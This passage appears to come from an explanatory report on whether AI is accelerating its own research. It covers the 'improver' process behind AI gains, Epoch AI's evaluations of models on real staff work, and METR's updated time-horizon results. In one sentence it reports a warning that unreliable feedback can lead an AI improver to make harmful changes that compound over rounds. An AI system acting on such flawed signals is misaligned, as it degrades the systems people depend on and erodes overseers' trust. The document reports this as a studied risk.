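Self-sustaining acceleration would require the process that improves AI systems to get better too. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, call this process the improver and distinguish improving it from improving the AI system itself. A system can keep getting better while its improver stays the same. For example, AlphaEvolve's discovery made Gemini cheaper to train but did little to make AlphaEvolve better at finding the next saving. Liu and colleagues also warn that unreliable feedback can lead an improver to make harmful changes, and that these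 errors can build up over repeated rounds.

### Work without a clear score

AI is weaker at research that a computer can't easily grade. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye gave AI models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65% each.

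A month later, Hong reported on six models, including newer versions of both, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's capabilities index.

This also matters for METR's estimate, because Anthropic's AECI is a version of the same index. Even if AECI scores rise twice as fast, AI's ability to do research may not be improving twice as fast.

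METR's own tests show a similar divide. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update of 20 November, extended METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

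One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which works best when a program can check the answer immediately. Programs can do this for code and mathematics, but not for the choice of a research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong.

These weaknesses are a reason to doubt that AI already multiplies research labour by ten. If people still do the work that needs judgment at their old speed, a tenfold gain requires that this work originally took no more than a tenth of researchers' time.
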